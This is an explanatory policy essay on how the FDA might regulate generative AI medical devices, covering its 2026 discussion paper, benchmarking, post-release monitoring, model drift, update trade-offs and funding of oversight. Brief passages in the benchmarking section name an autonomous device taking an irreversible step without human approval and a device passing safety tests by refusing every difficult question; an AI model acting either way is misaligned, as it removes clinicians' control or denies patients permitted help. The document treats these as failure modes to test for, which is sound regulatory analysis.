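Hardly any generative AI devices are in regulated use yet. A US health department spokesperson told MedTech Dive in September 2026 that the FDA had not authorised any. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain clearance, cites a counterexample from UpDoc, a product that uses a language model and received clearance in December 2025. But Innolitics describes that product as a conversation built around a fixed protocol, so the disagreement may be about what counts as a generative device.

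### The August 2026 discussion paper

The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, released on 18 August 2026, is a discussion paper with 26 questions for the public and does not set policy. The agency states that it is neither draft nor final guidance, and leaves open whether the paper's ideas would need new legal powers.

The paper describes a way to assess risk along two axes. One is how independently the device acts, and the other is how serious the harm could be if someone relied on a wrong output. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) gives the four positions on the first axis:

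- information that doesn't direct anyone to act, such as a score for future heart disease
- information that does, such as a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care
- action under a health professional's supervision
- fully autonomous action

Risk generally rises with a device's independence, but the consequences can matter more. Automatically prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep throat is less risky than automatically ordering clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. A device that only gives information can also be high risk. According to Innolitics, in the paper's examples, advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain is high risk, while suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low risk.

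The FDA would judge an output by its substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" to a clear instruction wouldn't make it less directive. A chat that begins with general information can turn into a recommendation several messages later, so manufacturers would need to test realistic conversations as well as single questions. The agency is also considering whether to rank devices used by patients as riskier, because patients are less able to spot a wrong answer. It counts sending too few or too many people to hospital as errors, since too few delays care, while too many causes anxiety and unnecessary treatment, and eventually people stop trusting the advice.

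A manufacturer can't yet use the grid to determine how much evidence to collect. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), another law firm's analysis, points out that the FDA's paper doesn't match positions on the grid to particular tests or to the three existing classes of medical device.

### Benchmarks, then clinical confirmation

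Traditional software testing uses a representative sample of inputs. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* that the FDA thinks the range of possible inputs to a generative device may be too large for this to be practical. The agency is considering a competency assessment instead, loosely modelled on how doctors qualify without seeing every possible case.

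The paper cites an article by Bakul Patel of Google and David Blumenthal of Harvard that proposed exams, supervised practice and periodic recertification for clinical AI. According to Craven (2026), in *Experts propose new framework for overseeing genAI health tools*, Patel and Blumenthal called this an oversight mechanism and expressly not a regulatory scheme. The FDA is considering a version of it for device reviews, which would go further than they proposed.

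The first stage would be benchmarking, meaning large-scale testing away from patients. The manufacturer would test the finished device with its prompt, documents and filters in place, since a good score for the foundation model alone reveals little about the product. Innolitics lists ten elements, which fall into four groups:

| Group | What the tests would cover | Example of a failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
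| Safety | Recognising emergencies, staying within the device's purpose, admitting uncertainty | Confident advice based on outdated information |
| Clinical proficiency | Knowledge, gathering information, calculations, communication | Settling on a diagnosis before asking enough questions |
| Generalisability | Repeated and reworded questions, different groups of patients | Different advice when the same symptoms come in another order |
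| Autonomous tasks | Planning, using other software, stopping for human approval | An irreversible step without a human check |

A device could also fail by refusing too often, so a manufacturer couldn't pass the safety tests by making it decline every difficult question.

The manufacturer would set the methods and pass marks beforehand. The graders, whether people or language models, would have to be independent of both the device's manufacturer and the developer of its model. Public benchmarks are a problem because a foundation model may have seen the questions and answers during training. The 2022 work on reusing test data dealt with developers who gradually learn about a test set from their results, but a foundation model can be exposed to the test data before the device maker starts work.

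Clinical confirmation would come second. The paper describes five approaches, in rising order of rigour and patient exposure:

1. Retrospective tests on stored inputs from real patients
2. Shadow deployment
3. Conversations with actors trained to play patients
4. Clinicians' review of the device's output on real cases
5. A prospective study, which could be a randomised trial

The FDA doesn't expect every device to need a prospective study, and the choice would depend on risk.

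The cheaper methods suit some generative devices better than others. Software that drafts scan reports can run silently while a radiologist works. A patient-advice device is harder to test this way because what patients write next depends on what the device has just asked. A stored conversation shows only how the device would answer the next message. Actors can respond to its questions and play a rare emergency as often as the test requires, though they may describe symptoms more clearly than a frightened patient in pain.

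The choice of comparison could decide whether a device passes. Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats "board exam" model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) reports that the agency is considering comparing devices with a panel of clinicians or a "median clinician in practice". If the panel would send all of 100 emergencies to hospital and the median clinician would send 85, a device that sends 90 passes when compared with the median clinician but may fail when compared with the panel. For a device that assists a doctor, it may be better to compare the doctor's performance with and without it.

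Lenz (2026) argues in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the paper doesn't explain how a manufacturer should derive acceptance criteria for a product with varying outputs, and that this question should come before any discussion of risk or testing. Her objection is a good one, because a benchmark without a justified pass mark can rank devices but can't show which are acceptable.

### Monitoring the device and the model behind it

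The paper describes three forms of monitoring after release:

- **Repeated benchmarking.** The manufacturer runs the device through its tests again at intervals and compares the results with preset thresholds.
- **Clinician review.** Independent clinicians read a sample of real inputs and outputs.
- **Watching for decline.** The manufacturer tracks performance for signs of drift in the patients, the data or the model's components.

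Repeated benchmarking, like any fixed test, can miss a change in the patients. Medical Device Network's *FDA seeks industry feedback on AI medical device safety monitoring* (2025) reports the FDA's related view that static benchmarks aren't designed to predict behaviour in changing clinical settings.

The agency also asks whether other AI software could do some of the monitoring, and recognises that somebody would have to evaluate the monitor too. If the device and its monitor ran on the same foundation model, they might well make the same mistakes.

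Arnold & Porter explain that the FDA's options for handling changes to the device range from a note in the manufacturer's own quality records to authorisation before the change takes effect. A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) would fall between the two. Under any of these options, the manufacturer could repeat the original benchmark and compare the new results with those from before release.

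In a PCCP, the manufacturer has to describe changes in advance, but it can't describe a model that another company hasn't built yet. It could instead specify the tests that any replacement model must pass. The FDA's current guidance recommends that a plan contain a limited number of specific changes, so it isn't clear that the agency would accept this looser plan.

A manufacturer also needs to know when the model has changed. The paper includes a question about contracts and technical controls for this purpose. A contract could require the developer to notify the manufacturer of updates and to keep a named version running until the manufacturer has tested the next one (version pinning). Innolitics advises companies to negotiate both now. However, a pinned version lasts only as long as the developer is willing to host it, and a small device company may have little bargaining power.

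#### The voluntary master file

Device makers may also know little about how a foundation model works. To address this, the FDA has suggested a Foundation Model Device Master File. The model's developer would send confidential information to the agency, and device makers with the developer's permission could refer to the file in their own applications without seeing its contents. A lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive compares this to drug regulation, where the maker of a gel capsule can disclose the capsule's ingredients to the FDA without revealing them to the drug company.

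The file could cover the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, known failures, results for different patient groups and commitments about updates. Having a file wouldn't mean the model was approved for any medical use, and the device maker would still have to show that its own product is safe and effective.

The scheme would be voluntary, and the paper acknowledges that developers have limited incentive to disclose. Medical devices are probably a small market for a company selling a general-purpose model. Even a complete file would describe only the version of the model that existed when the developer wrote the file, so the commitments about updates may be its most useful part.

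### A model replaced overnight

Suppose 3,000 recently discharged patients a day ask a device about their symptoms, and 60 of them have an emergency. The device runs on another company's model, which that company replaces one night without notice. These are the results before and after:

| Patients told to seek urgent care each day | Old model | New model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Emergencies (60 patients) | 57 | 53 |
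| Everyone else (2,940 patients) | 235 | 147 |
| Total | 292 | 200 |

The new model spares 88 people a day an unnecessary trip but misses about four more emergencies. Sensitivity for emergencies has fallen from 95% to 88%, so a manufacturer with a non-inferiority margin of 5 percentage points for emergencies would reject the model.

**Version pinning** would prevent the overnight switch by keeping the old model in place until the manufacturer had tested the new one. A PCCP alone wouldn't, because it binds the manufacturer, which didn't make the change.

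An **output filter** could block an answer that recommends a dangerous dose. It would be less likely to catch a reassuring answer that sounds sensible but leaves out the advice to go to hospital. A separate check for danger signs in the patient's messages might catch some of these cases.

A **nightly benchmark** would work well. On 400 scripted emergencies, the old model fails about 20 and the new one about 48. Chance alone typically moves such a count by about four, so the manufacturer would detect the decline by the next morning. This assumes that the scripts include the kinds of emergency the new model misses. If it has become worse only at recognising strokes described in Spanish, a benchmark written entirely in English would not detect the problem.

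**Watching for decline** would also raise an alarm on the first day, because total referrals fall by 92 and normally vary by about 16. But nearly all of that fall comes from sparing people unnecessary trips. If the new model had only missed the same emergencies, the total would have dropped from 292 to 288, which is too small a change to raise an alarm.

**Clinician review** depends heavily on how the manufacturer picks the sample. If clinicians read 200 random conversations a week, they see about four emergencies. By the same calculation as for the 90% alert, they need about 82 to detect the fall reliably, which takes 20 weeks. The device would miss around 600 extra emergencies in that time. If software first selects conversations that mention danger signs, so that 30% of the sample are emergencies, detection takes about ten days and the device would miss about 40 extra emergencies.

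The manufacturer also has to find the affected patients. It could run their stored messages through the old model and contact everyone that model would have sent to urgent care. This requires records of which version answered each patient, and access to a model that its developer may have withdrawn. The replay is imperfect because the old model might have asked different questions.

### Less evidence before release, more monitoring after

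The paper's central question is whether the FDA may accept greater uncertainty when it authorises a generative device if the manufacturer monitors it more closely afterwards.

Innolitics supports the policy, arguing that a study before release tests one version on one group of patients, months before anyone uses the product, and can cost enough to bankrupt a small company. Monitoring continues as the device changes and can detect failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics would benefit commercially from the policy, but the overnight replacement supports part of its argument, because no study of the old model could have revealed the new model's mistakes.

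However, monitoring detects harm only after it has reached patients. If a device handles 100 test emergencies without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%. After 1,000 successful tests, the limit is about 0.3%. With 60 emergencies a day, the device could miss nearly two a day at the higher rate, or about one every five or six days at the lower rate. If monitoring takes 30 days to establish the true rate, as many as 54 patients could be harmed after the smaller test, compared with about five after the larger one.

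A limited release would reduce that risk. If only a tenth of the patients used the device for those 30 days, the worst case after the smaller test would also be about five. The trade is therefore much easier to defend when the manufacturer expands access in steps and the errors show up quickly.

It also depends on which evidence the manufacturer postpones. Scripted conversations cost little, so the manufacturer has little reason to run fewer of them. Evidence on rare harms, or on how patients behave after months of use, may be impossible to collect before release.

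Companies might also fail to do the monitoring, since they have less reason to look for faults once a product is on sale. Kayla Cristales, a lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive, expects the FDA to rely heavily on companies to report on their own devices. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, welcomed the paper's attention to monitoring because she considers current standards too loose. But in her experience, vendors don't always make sure their products keep working well. Her comments support more monitoring, but they don't support requiring less evidence beforehand.

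Lenz notes that the FDA's guidance on weighing benefits and risks already allows data collected after release to settle remaining questions about a device's effectiveness, but in her experience the agency has been reluctant to use that option. She also thinks the paper's ideas for monitoring may require new legal powers, whereas the tests before release seem to fit existing procedures. If the FDA can't be sure of enforcing monitoring after release, it has good reason to hesitate before approving a device with such questions still open.

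A pilot programme called TEMPO may provide some evidence. MedTech Dive reports that it exempts participating companies from authorisation before release while they collect data from real use. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent. The pilot would be more informative about this trade-off if the FDA published how many problems the companies found, how long they took to find them and how many patients the problems affected.

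### What the comments asked for

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, and the advice conflicted. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that commenters included patients, healthcare providers and device companies.

Provider groups want device makers to be responsible for the safety and performance of generative devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). This argument is persuasive for benchmarking, which a hospital can't easily do for every product it buys, but weaker for patient outcomes, because the hospital holds those records. A device maker may also be unable to explain a fault in a model it licensed from someone else.

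Relying on doctors to catch errors also has limits. Chevon Rariy, a doctor who sits on the FDA's digital health advisory committee, told Craven in March 2026 that clinicians are already overstretched and can't realistically audit every output. The American Medical Association (AMA) called for risk-based oversight that protects patients while supporting responsible innovation.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation whose members include device makers, foundation model companies and health systems, sets out its views in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). It supports the two axes but wants clear criteria and worked examples so that reviewers place similar devices consistently. It opposes using the grid as a new classification system and warns that sharp boundaries would encourage companies to design around the categories instead of the risks.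 It would also replace general "competency" with tests of the specific tasks a device is meant to perform.

The Chamber also argues that the FDA shouldn't presume a device is riskier just because patients use it. Its example is that a tool that prepares questions for a future appointment is safer than one that recommends an immediate change in medication. That's true, but the axis for consequences already accounts for this difference. The example doesn't address the FDA's concern that a patient is less likely than a doctor to notice when either tool is wrong.

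Device companies want different things from the FDA. In interviews with MedTech Dive, the head of Aidoc, which makes imaging software, called specific guidance helpful but not critical, while the head of UpDoc praised the paper and warned that companies would otherwise face a patchwork of rules. A lawyer who advises such companies said many were staying with administrative tools until the agency clarified its requirements. Al-Faruque (2025) reports in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA’s regulatory approach to generative AI* that, in an earlier consultation, the industry group AdvaMed argued that the agency's existing powers were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted updated pathways.

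The policy director of Generation Patient, a charity for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that he wanted more oversight of chatbots and AI companions, whether or not companies market them for health. The discussion paper covers only products that meet the legal definition of a medical device, so its controls may not apply when someone asks a general chatbot about chest pain.

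US and British officials discussed their work on rules better suited to generative AI at The MedTech Conference in Boston in October 2026, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*. When the paper came out, Michelle Tarver, director of the FDA's device centre, had said the resulting approach could become a model for other countries.

Formal American guidance could still be months or years away. Covington compares the situation to the FDA's 2019 discussion paper on AI devices that change. The agency authorised the first PCCPs in 2020, well before Congress passed the law on them or the FDA issued its guidance. If generative devices follow the same course, manufacturers will learn how much uncertainty the agency will accept from its decisions on the first few applications.

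## How should safety be weighed against faster improvement?

The FDA's question about accepting more uncertainty before release also applies to non-generative devices. Every test of an update takes time, and patients have to rely on the older model until the test ends. How much testing is worthwhile depends on how much patients lose by staying on the older model and how often updates go wrong.

### Models that nobody changed

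Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, tested a model that predicts which emergency patients will need a hospital bed, using only what the nurse records on arrival. They trained it on 133,814 visits to a hospital in Perth, Australia, in 2016 and 2017, then ran it on 455,496 visits from 2018 to 2023. They compared leaving the model unchanged with retraining it every three or six months. Adding up the patients' predicted risks gives a forecast of the beds needed each day, which averaged about 62.

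| Average for 2018–2023 | Unchanged | Retrained every six months | Retrained every three months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AUROC | 0.875 | 0.893 | 0.892 |
| Error in the daily bed forecast | 7.4 beds | 4.0 beds | 4.5 beds |
| Calibration error (0 is ideal) | 0.047 | 0.026 | 0.028 |
| Sensitivity | 65.6% | 64.5% | 64.8% |
| Specificity | 90.8% | 95.4% | 95.1% |

The unchanged model's AUROC was higher than the 0.860 it had on its original data, so a hospital tracking only AUROC would have seen no problem. But its calibration error had roughly quadrupled, from 0.012. The decline took years to develop, with the three versions performing similarly in 2018 and differing most in 2022 and 2023. The worst quarter was the first of 2022, during Western Australia's first major COVID-19 wave.

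*Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance* found a similar pattern in a model that predicts severe tooth loss from a US health survey. Between 2016 and 2024, the unchanged model's AUROC fell only from 0.864 to 0.850, but by 2024, 79 people had severe tooth loss for every 100 the model predicted. Shifting the intercept by about −0.36 would correct the average predicted risk, and that shift is within the ±0.5 guardrail in the recalibration example.

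Old data can remain useful for even longer. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* used records from Hong Kong's public hospitals to train ten models, one for each year from 2008 to 2017, and tested them all on patients from 2018. The model trained on 2008 data had an AUROC of 0.852, compared with 0.878 for the one trained on 2017 data. The model trained on 2013 data scored highest, at 0.881. AUROC measures only how well a model ranks patients by risk, and the accuracy of the predicted risks themselves may have declined more than the ranking did.

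Those three studies used stored records. *Validation is not enough* followed four systems in daily clinical use whose models and thresholds stayed the same. Calibration drifted in all of them, often before any detectable change in ranking. The decline was more closely linked to missing or late inputs than to changes in the patients.

In *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI*, a review of the field, law professor Price (2026) states that an unchanged model typically gets worse over time. He cites a study that found a decline in 91% of 128 combinations of models and datasets. *High Time for Pathology AI* cautions that this study covered several fields and doesn't show what share of pathology tools will decline. The clinical results support the narrower claim that calibration tends to worsen over several years, while ranking often doesn't. Recalibration, which is among the safest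 updates, could therefore correct much of the decline.

### Models that developers updated

Retraining nearly halved the error in Perth's bed forecasts. Retraining every six months also reduced false predictions of admission by about 32 per 1,000 patients. Missed admissions rose by about three per 1,000, which could be due to chance. The bed forecasts still kept getting worse, partly because each round of training used all the earlier visits and so gave recent changes little weight. Retraining every three months was no better than every six, which suggests that delaying each release by a few weeks for more testing would have done little harm at this hospital.

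Hospitals can delay an improvement as much as regulators can. Many were still using the first version of Epic's sepsis model three years after the company released a more accurate one.

More training data doesn't always help. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* found that the benefit of extra data depended on the type of hospital, and cited earlier work in which data from certain hospitals made a model less accurate and less fair. In *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems*, Hatherley and Sparrow (2022) describe a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low risk. The pattern in its training data was real but misleading, because doctors had treated those patients more intensively. Nobody used that model on patients, but retraining a model already in use could cause the same kind of error.

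Published cases of an update harming patients are hard to find. This is only weak reassurance, because Rosenthal and colleagues report few examples of anyone updating a deployed model, and incident reports rarely reveal a gradual decline in a model's performance.

Developers also have to decide which updates to retest. *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography* describes breast-screening software that its developer updated during a long evaluation. The researchers retested its accuracy after changes to the model's architecture but considered retesting redundant after code corrections. Skipping those tests saves time but is risky, because a code correction could easily cause a fault like the one in Toronto, where a different image format was enough to make a model flag every kidney. Running a few hundred stored cases after every change would take little time.

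An update can also disrupt clinicians' habits. Hatherley and Sparrow argue that clinicians will struggle to know how far to trust a tool that keeps changing, and Price warns that updates can break established workflows. Neither gives a measured case, but suppose an alert catches 80 of 100 patients with sepsis, and 15 of the 20 it misses are recovering from surgery. Nurses have learned this, so they check surgical patients themselves and find 12 of the 15, bringing the total to 92. A new version catches 85, but the 15 it misses are scattered among patients for whom the nurses have learned to rely on the alert, so the nurses find only three. The total falls to 88 even though the model has improved.

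The nurses would eventually adjust, and sooner if the developer told them which patients the new version misses. Price cites an analysis of incident reports in which problems with human use or workflow were four times as likely to harm patients as technical faults. Some of these problems show up in tests with staff, as they did at Penda Health.

Sometimes the hospital shouldn't update the model. If a sepsis alert gets worse because blood results arrive late, retraining it on the affected records would adapt it to a delay that somebody ought to fix. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends finding the cause of a decline before deciding whether to retrain.

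### Releasing at once or waiting a month

A hypothetical hospital network sees 1,000 patients with a particular disease each month. An update to its diagnostic software has a 90% chance of raising sensitivity by 2 percentage points and a 10% chance of lowering it by 10. A month of testing would show whether the update raises or lowers sensitivity.

If the network releases the update at once, it has a 90% chance of detecting 20 more cases during that month, an average gain of 18. It also has a 10% chance of missing 100 more cases a month until somebody notices. The better choice depends on how long that takes:

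| Time to detect a bad version | Average loss | Net effect of releasing at once | Waiting is better if the chance of a bad version is above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half a month | 5 cases | 13 more cases detected | 29% |
| One month | 10 cases | 8 more | 17% |
| Two months | 20 cases | 2 fewer | 9% |
| Six months | 60 cases | 42 fewer | 3% |

Faster follow-up can therefore justify lighter testing before release. With these numbers, releasing immediately is better if follow-up takes less than 1.8 times as long as the test it replaces.

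A network of this size has enough patients for fast follow-up. By the earlier calculation, detecting a 10-point fall from 90% sensitivity takes 69 true cases, which the network sees in about two days. If detection takes two months, the likely reasons are slow diagnoses or a lack of checking. A network that waited for incident reports could easily take six months. According to Price, almost a third of reports in the FDA's database arrive late, and most of those are more than six months overdue.

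Small declines can do more total harm than large ones if the network gets outcomes quickly. A 10-point fall takes 69 cases to detect, by which time the software has missed about seven extra patients. A 2-point fall takes 1,471 cases to detect, and the software misses about 29 extra patients in that time. If diagnoses take months to confirm, the large fall does more harm, because the network no longer detects it much sooner than the small one.

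The 10% chance of a bad version is the hardest number to justify. If two of a developer's last 20 updates were bad, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 32%. If it takes two months to detect a bad version, waiting is better at a rate of 32%, but immediate release is better at 1%. The developer also has a commercial reason to choose a low estimate.

An average doesn't show the worst case, which in the two-month example is 200 extra missed patients. Starting with a fifth of the network would reduce that to 40. It would also divide the average gain and the average loss by five, so it wouldn't change which is larger. But a hospital may reasonably accept a smaller average benefit to limit the harm in the worst case.

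The example leaves out false alarms. It also treats a patient missed because of the new version the same as one missed because the network kept the old version. Both patients go undiagnosed, though many people would judge the first miss more harshly because the hospital introduced the fault. A policy that counts only the harm from updates will delay good updates too long, as strict error control did in the 2019 simulations by Feng and colleagues.

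Lighter testing also depends on someone doing the follow-up. For more than 30 years, drug regulators have allowed early approval on limited evidence, on condition that the company completes further trials. Hillis, Visser and colleagues (2024), in *The lucent yet opaque challenge of regulating artificial intelligence in radiology*, note that many of these trials remained unfinished or failed to confirm the benefit. They still support conditional clearance for AI, because hospitals can assess software continuously, so regulators could be stricter than they have been with drugs. That would require regulators to withdraw a product when the evidence doesn't arrive.

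### Is it fair if performance varies?

Some objections to adaptive systems apply even if average performance improves. The philosophers Hatherley and Sparrow distinguish changes in a system over time (diachronic evolution) from differences between copies at different sites (synchronic variation). They argue that both can undermine informed consent and that differences between sites can also lead to unequal care.

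Their argument about consent concerns treatment that AI helps deliver, such as robotic surgery. It doesn't extend to an adaptive sepsis alert, because doctors don't usually have to tell patients which software informed a recommendation. A patient who returns for treatment a year later, or moves to another hospital, may face different risks from what appears to be the same system. A standard explanation might no longer be accurate, and the manufacturer may not know the risks of that particular version.

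Models that learn locally could lead to unequal treatment between hospitals. One hospital's copy may keep improving while another's stops improving or develops a bias against some of its patients. Patients at the second hospital could eventually receive care based on an effectively obsolete product.

However, care already varies. Two surgeons can have different complication rates, and patients rarely hear about the difference before they consent. Hatherley and Sparrow acknowledge that clinicians already cope with changing tools and with different practices at different hospitals, but reply that adaptive systems may change too fast for clinicians to keep up.

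That reply is strongest for continuous learning, which is still rare. Price writes that the FDA has not authorised any AI system that changes its own parameters automatically, although insulin pumps adjust to their wearers under a fixed rule. The reply is weaker when a manufacturer releases a new version every few months, because it can explain each one to clinicians.

Locking a model also doesn't ensure that it performs equally well on different data. When researchers applied the unchanged tooth-loss model to a second national survey, 135 people had the condition for every 100 predicted, a larger error than eight years of drift had caused in the first survey. Price adds that AI seems different from other medical technologies partly because people treat those technologies as more stable than they are.

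A surgeon whose work gets worse harms only that surgeon's patients, while a bad software update can affect every hospital that installs it on the same day. Separate local versions limit this danger, but somebody then has to monitor each one. Hatherley and Sparrow also point out that having more versions makes it more likely that one will go badly wrong.

Hospitals can avoid separate versions through federated learning, in which they jointly train one model without sharing patients' records. Suppose two hospitals each see 500 patients with a disease:

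| | Sensitivity at hospital A | Sensitivity at hospital B | Cases detected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Locked model | 80% | 70% | 750 |
| Separate models, each tuned locally | 88% | 72% | 800 |
| One model trained on both hospitals' data | 82% | 76% | 790 |

Local tuning helps both hospitals but widens the gap between them from 10 points to 16. The shared model detects ten fewer cases in total than local tuning, but hospital B's patients do better with it. People who want to detect the most cases would choose local tuning, and people who give priority to the worse-off hospital would choose the shared model. Neither group has a reason to keep the locked model. In practice, a shared model can also perform poorly for a minority whose illness differs from the majority's, and some hospitals can't afford the computing equipment it requires.

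Guardrails make consent easier. A doctor can't tell someone starting on an iLet what settings the pump will learn, but can explain the largest dose it will give automatically. Explaining the limits on change in this way would also suit other AI-assisted treatments, provided the hospital also records which version of the AI was used for each patient.

### Who does the checking, and who pays for it?

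Manufacturers have an incentive to write their change plans as broadly as possible because it is hard to predict which changes a product will need. Hillis and colleagues foresaw this in 2024 and warned that companies might not submit a plan at all if the process became too burdensome. The FDA prefers plans with a few specific changes, which discourages broad ones.

Reviewing every update separately isn't necessarily safer, because a series of 510(k) clearances can produce its own form of bio-creep. In Price's example, software for finding abnormalities in breast tissue on MRI scans served as the basis for clearing software that looks for brain abnormalities on CT scans. A narrow plan that compares every version with the original could be stricter than a series of reviews.

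Regulation can also limit what a product does. Hillis and colleagues compared the European and American versions of three programs for reading chest X-rays. The European versions covered 124, 10 and 15 findings, while the American versions covered 5, 2 and 1, respectively. The comparison didn't measure how accurately the programs detected the extra findings, so it doesn't show which regulator was right. But if the programs detected them accurately, American patients were missing out.

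Price argues that poorer health systems can't afford to monitor AI continuously, while richer ones have little incentive to, because insurers rarely pay for it. He cites a 2017 estimate that validating one kidney model and fitting it into a hospital's workflow cost $90,000, compared with more than $215,000 to develop it from scratch. If a hospital had to repeat even a third of the validation and integration work for each quarterly update, it would spend $120,000 a year on one model. A review published in October 2026, *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, similarly concludes that only a small number of well-resourced institutions can oversee their AI properly.

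Stricter monitoring rules could therefore widen the gap between hospitals. A small hospital might stop using a helpful product, or keep using it and do the checks badly. The rules could also favour large companies. CPI's *Beyond the Algorithm*, an article by lawyers, argues that the FDA's approach to updates steers hospitals towards vendors that can afford to comply and speeds up consolidation among device makers. The Paragon Health Institute proposal for targeted monitoring partly responds to the same concern.

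Price suggests that Medicare and Medicaid, the main US public insurance programmes, could fund hospitals' use of AI on condition that they report how well it works. He also proposes using the same data systems to share improvements as well as faults, so that hospitals could learn from one another's better results. The AAMC, which represents US medical schools and teaching hospitals, has asked the government to consider new ways of paying for AI. The AHA, which represents hospitals, wants risk-based standards for monitoring devices after release.

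Conditional payment seems the most promising of these ideas because it funds the organisations that hold the outcome data. It would work better if the manufacturer pooled the results, since a small hospital would still have too few cases even with the funding.

Legal liability could also change companies' behaviour. In November 2026, the AMA called for laws to protect doctors from liability when an AI product used as intended injures a patient (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026, *Docs' AI angst*). It also wants AI companies to carry adequate insurance and disclose performance data, and hospitals to be responsible for harm from products they require doctors to use. A company that had to pay for harm from a bad update would have a strong reason to test its updates. But if courts found it easier to blame an update than a failure to update, the company might leave an outdated model in place.

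### Models that hospitals build themselves

Many academic medical centres develop AI for their own patients. Most believe these models are exempt from FDA oversight because the centres don't sell them across state lines, according to Penn LDI's *How AI's Growing Role in Nursing Raises Questions About Safety*. If they are right, a centre can retrain a sepsis model every week without showing the change to a regulator, while a company selling a similar model may need an authorised plan for such changes.

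In 2026, Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner now at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, proposed that Congress create a separate framework for AI models that academic medical centres both develop and use. He argues that the law shouldn't treat these models as commercial devices or leave them unregulated. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports his proposal and the support of three experts RAPS interviewed.

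A hospital that builds its own model knows when the model changes, holds the outcome data and can return to an earlier version without waiting for a company. It can also correct a local problem that a national manufacturer might consider too small to fix. These are good reasons to allow faster updates to the hospital's model than to a product used in hundreds of hospitals.

But the people who build the model may also judge it, so the framework would need some independent checking. It would also need a rule for models used outside the institution that built them. An academic centre may run smaller community hospitals with quite different patients and records. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* found harmful shifts when researchers moved models from community hospitals to academic ones, and moving them the other way could cause similar problems.

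A separate framework could also add to an existing inconsistency. UC San Diego's *Response to the White House Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* argues that researchers and AI companies can face more scrutiny than vendors of electronic health records for models that do the same job. Under Gottlieb's plan, the rules for a sepsis alert would still depend partly on who built it. That difference is defensible if the hospital can detect and reverse a bad update faster than a company could. Any hospital, academic or not, could be required to demonstrate this before it qualified.

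### Looser rules for decision support

Decision support software gives clinicians information or suggestions, and US law excludes some of it from the definition of a medical device. In 2022, the FDA issued guidance that brought several risk-scoring tools under its oversight, including software that predicts sepsis or stroke, according to Healthcare Dive. Gottlieb criticised the agency's approach in *New FDA Policies Could Limit the Full Value of AI in Medicine* (2025). The Reason Foundation, which favours less regulation, argues in its *Comments to the Department of Health and Human Services* that developers removed useful features, such as urgent alerts and specific probabilities, so that their products wouldn't count as devices. Removing the probabilities also makes a tool harder to monitor, because hospitals can't check whether the predicted risks match actual outcomes.

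The FDA relaxed its guidance on 6 January 2026. Goodman and Morgan (2026), in *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research*, say that many generative tools that suggest diagnoses or take a patient's history could now reach clinics without the FDA review that the previous policy would probably have required. But *The FDA's AI Double-Talk* (2026), a RealClearHealth opinion article that favours wider use of medical AI, calls the change useful but modest.

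Goodman and Morgan, who study AI at the University of Maryland, welcome easier access to care but have two main concerns. The first is software that acts on its own and calls a doctor only for difficult cases. It has to recognise its own limits, which they consider a weakness of current AI. The second is the handover from software to doctor. A summary can leave out a serious symptom, or include so much detail that the doctor misses it or orders unnecessary tests. The FDA's criteria for avoiding review include whether a doctor can see the basis for a suggestion, but that doesn't show whether a busy doctor will notice the important details.

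The proposed trials would track doctors' decisions and patients' outcomes, but much of the data will belong to companies that don't have to share it. If a product isn't legally a device, its maker can also update it without an authorised change plan and has no duty under device law to report malfunctions. The developer can still set guardrails and test each version in stages, but a hospital that wants proof of this has to ask for it in the contract.

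State governments could fill some of the gap. *Preemption at the Intersection of Health Care and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that federal agencies review only a fraction of the AI that affects patients' care, and that every state introduced AI legislation in 2025. But that December, President Trump signed an executive order meant to undo most state AI laws and discourage new ones.
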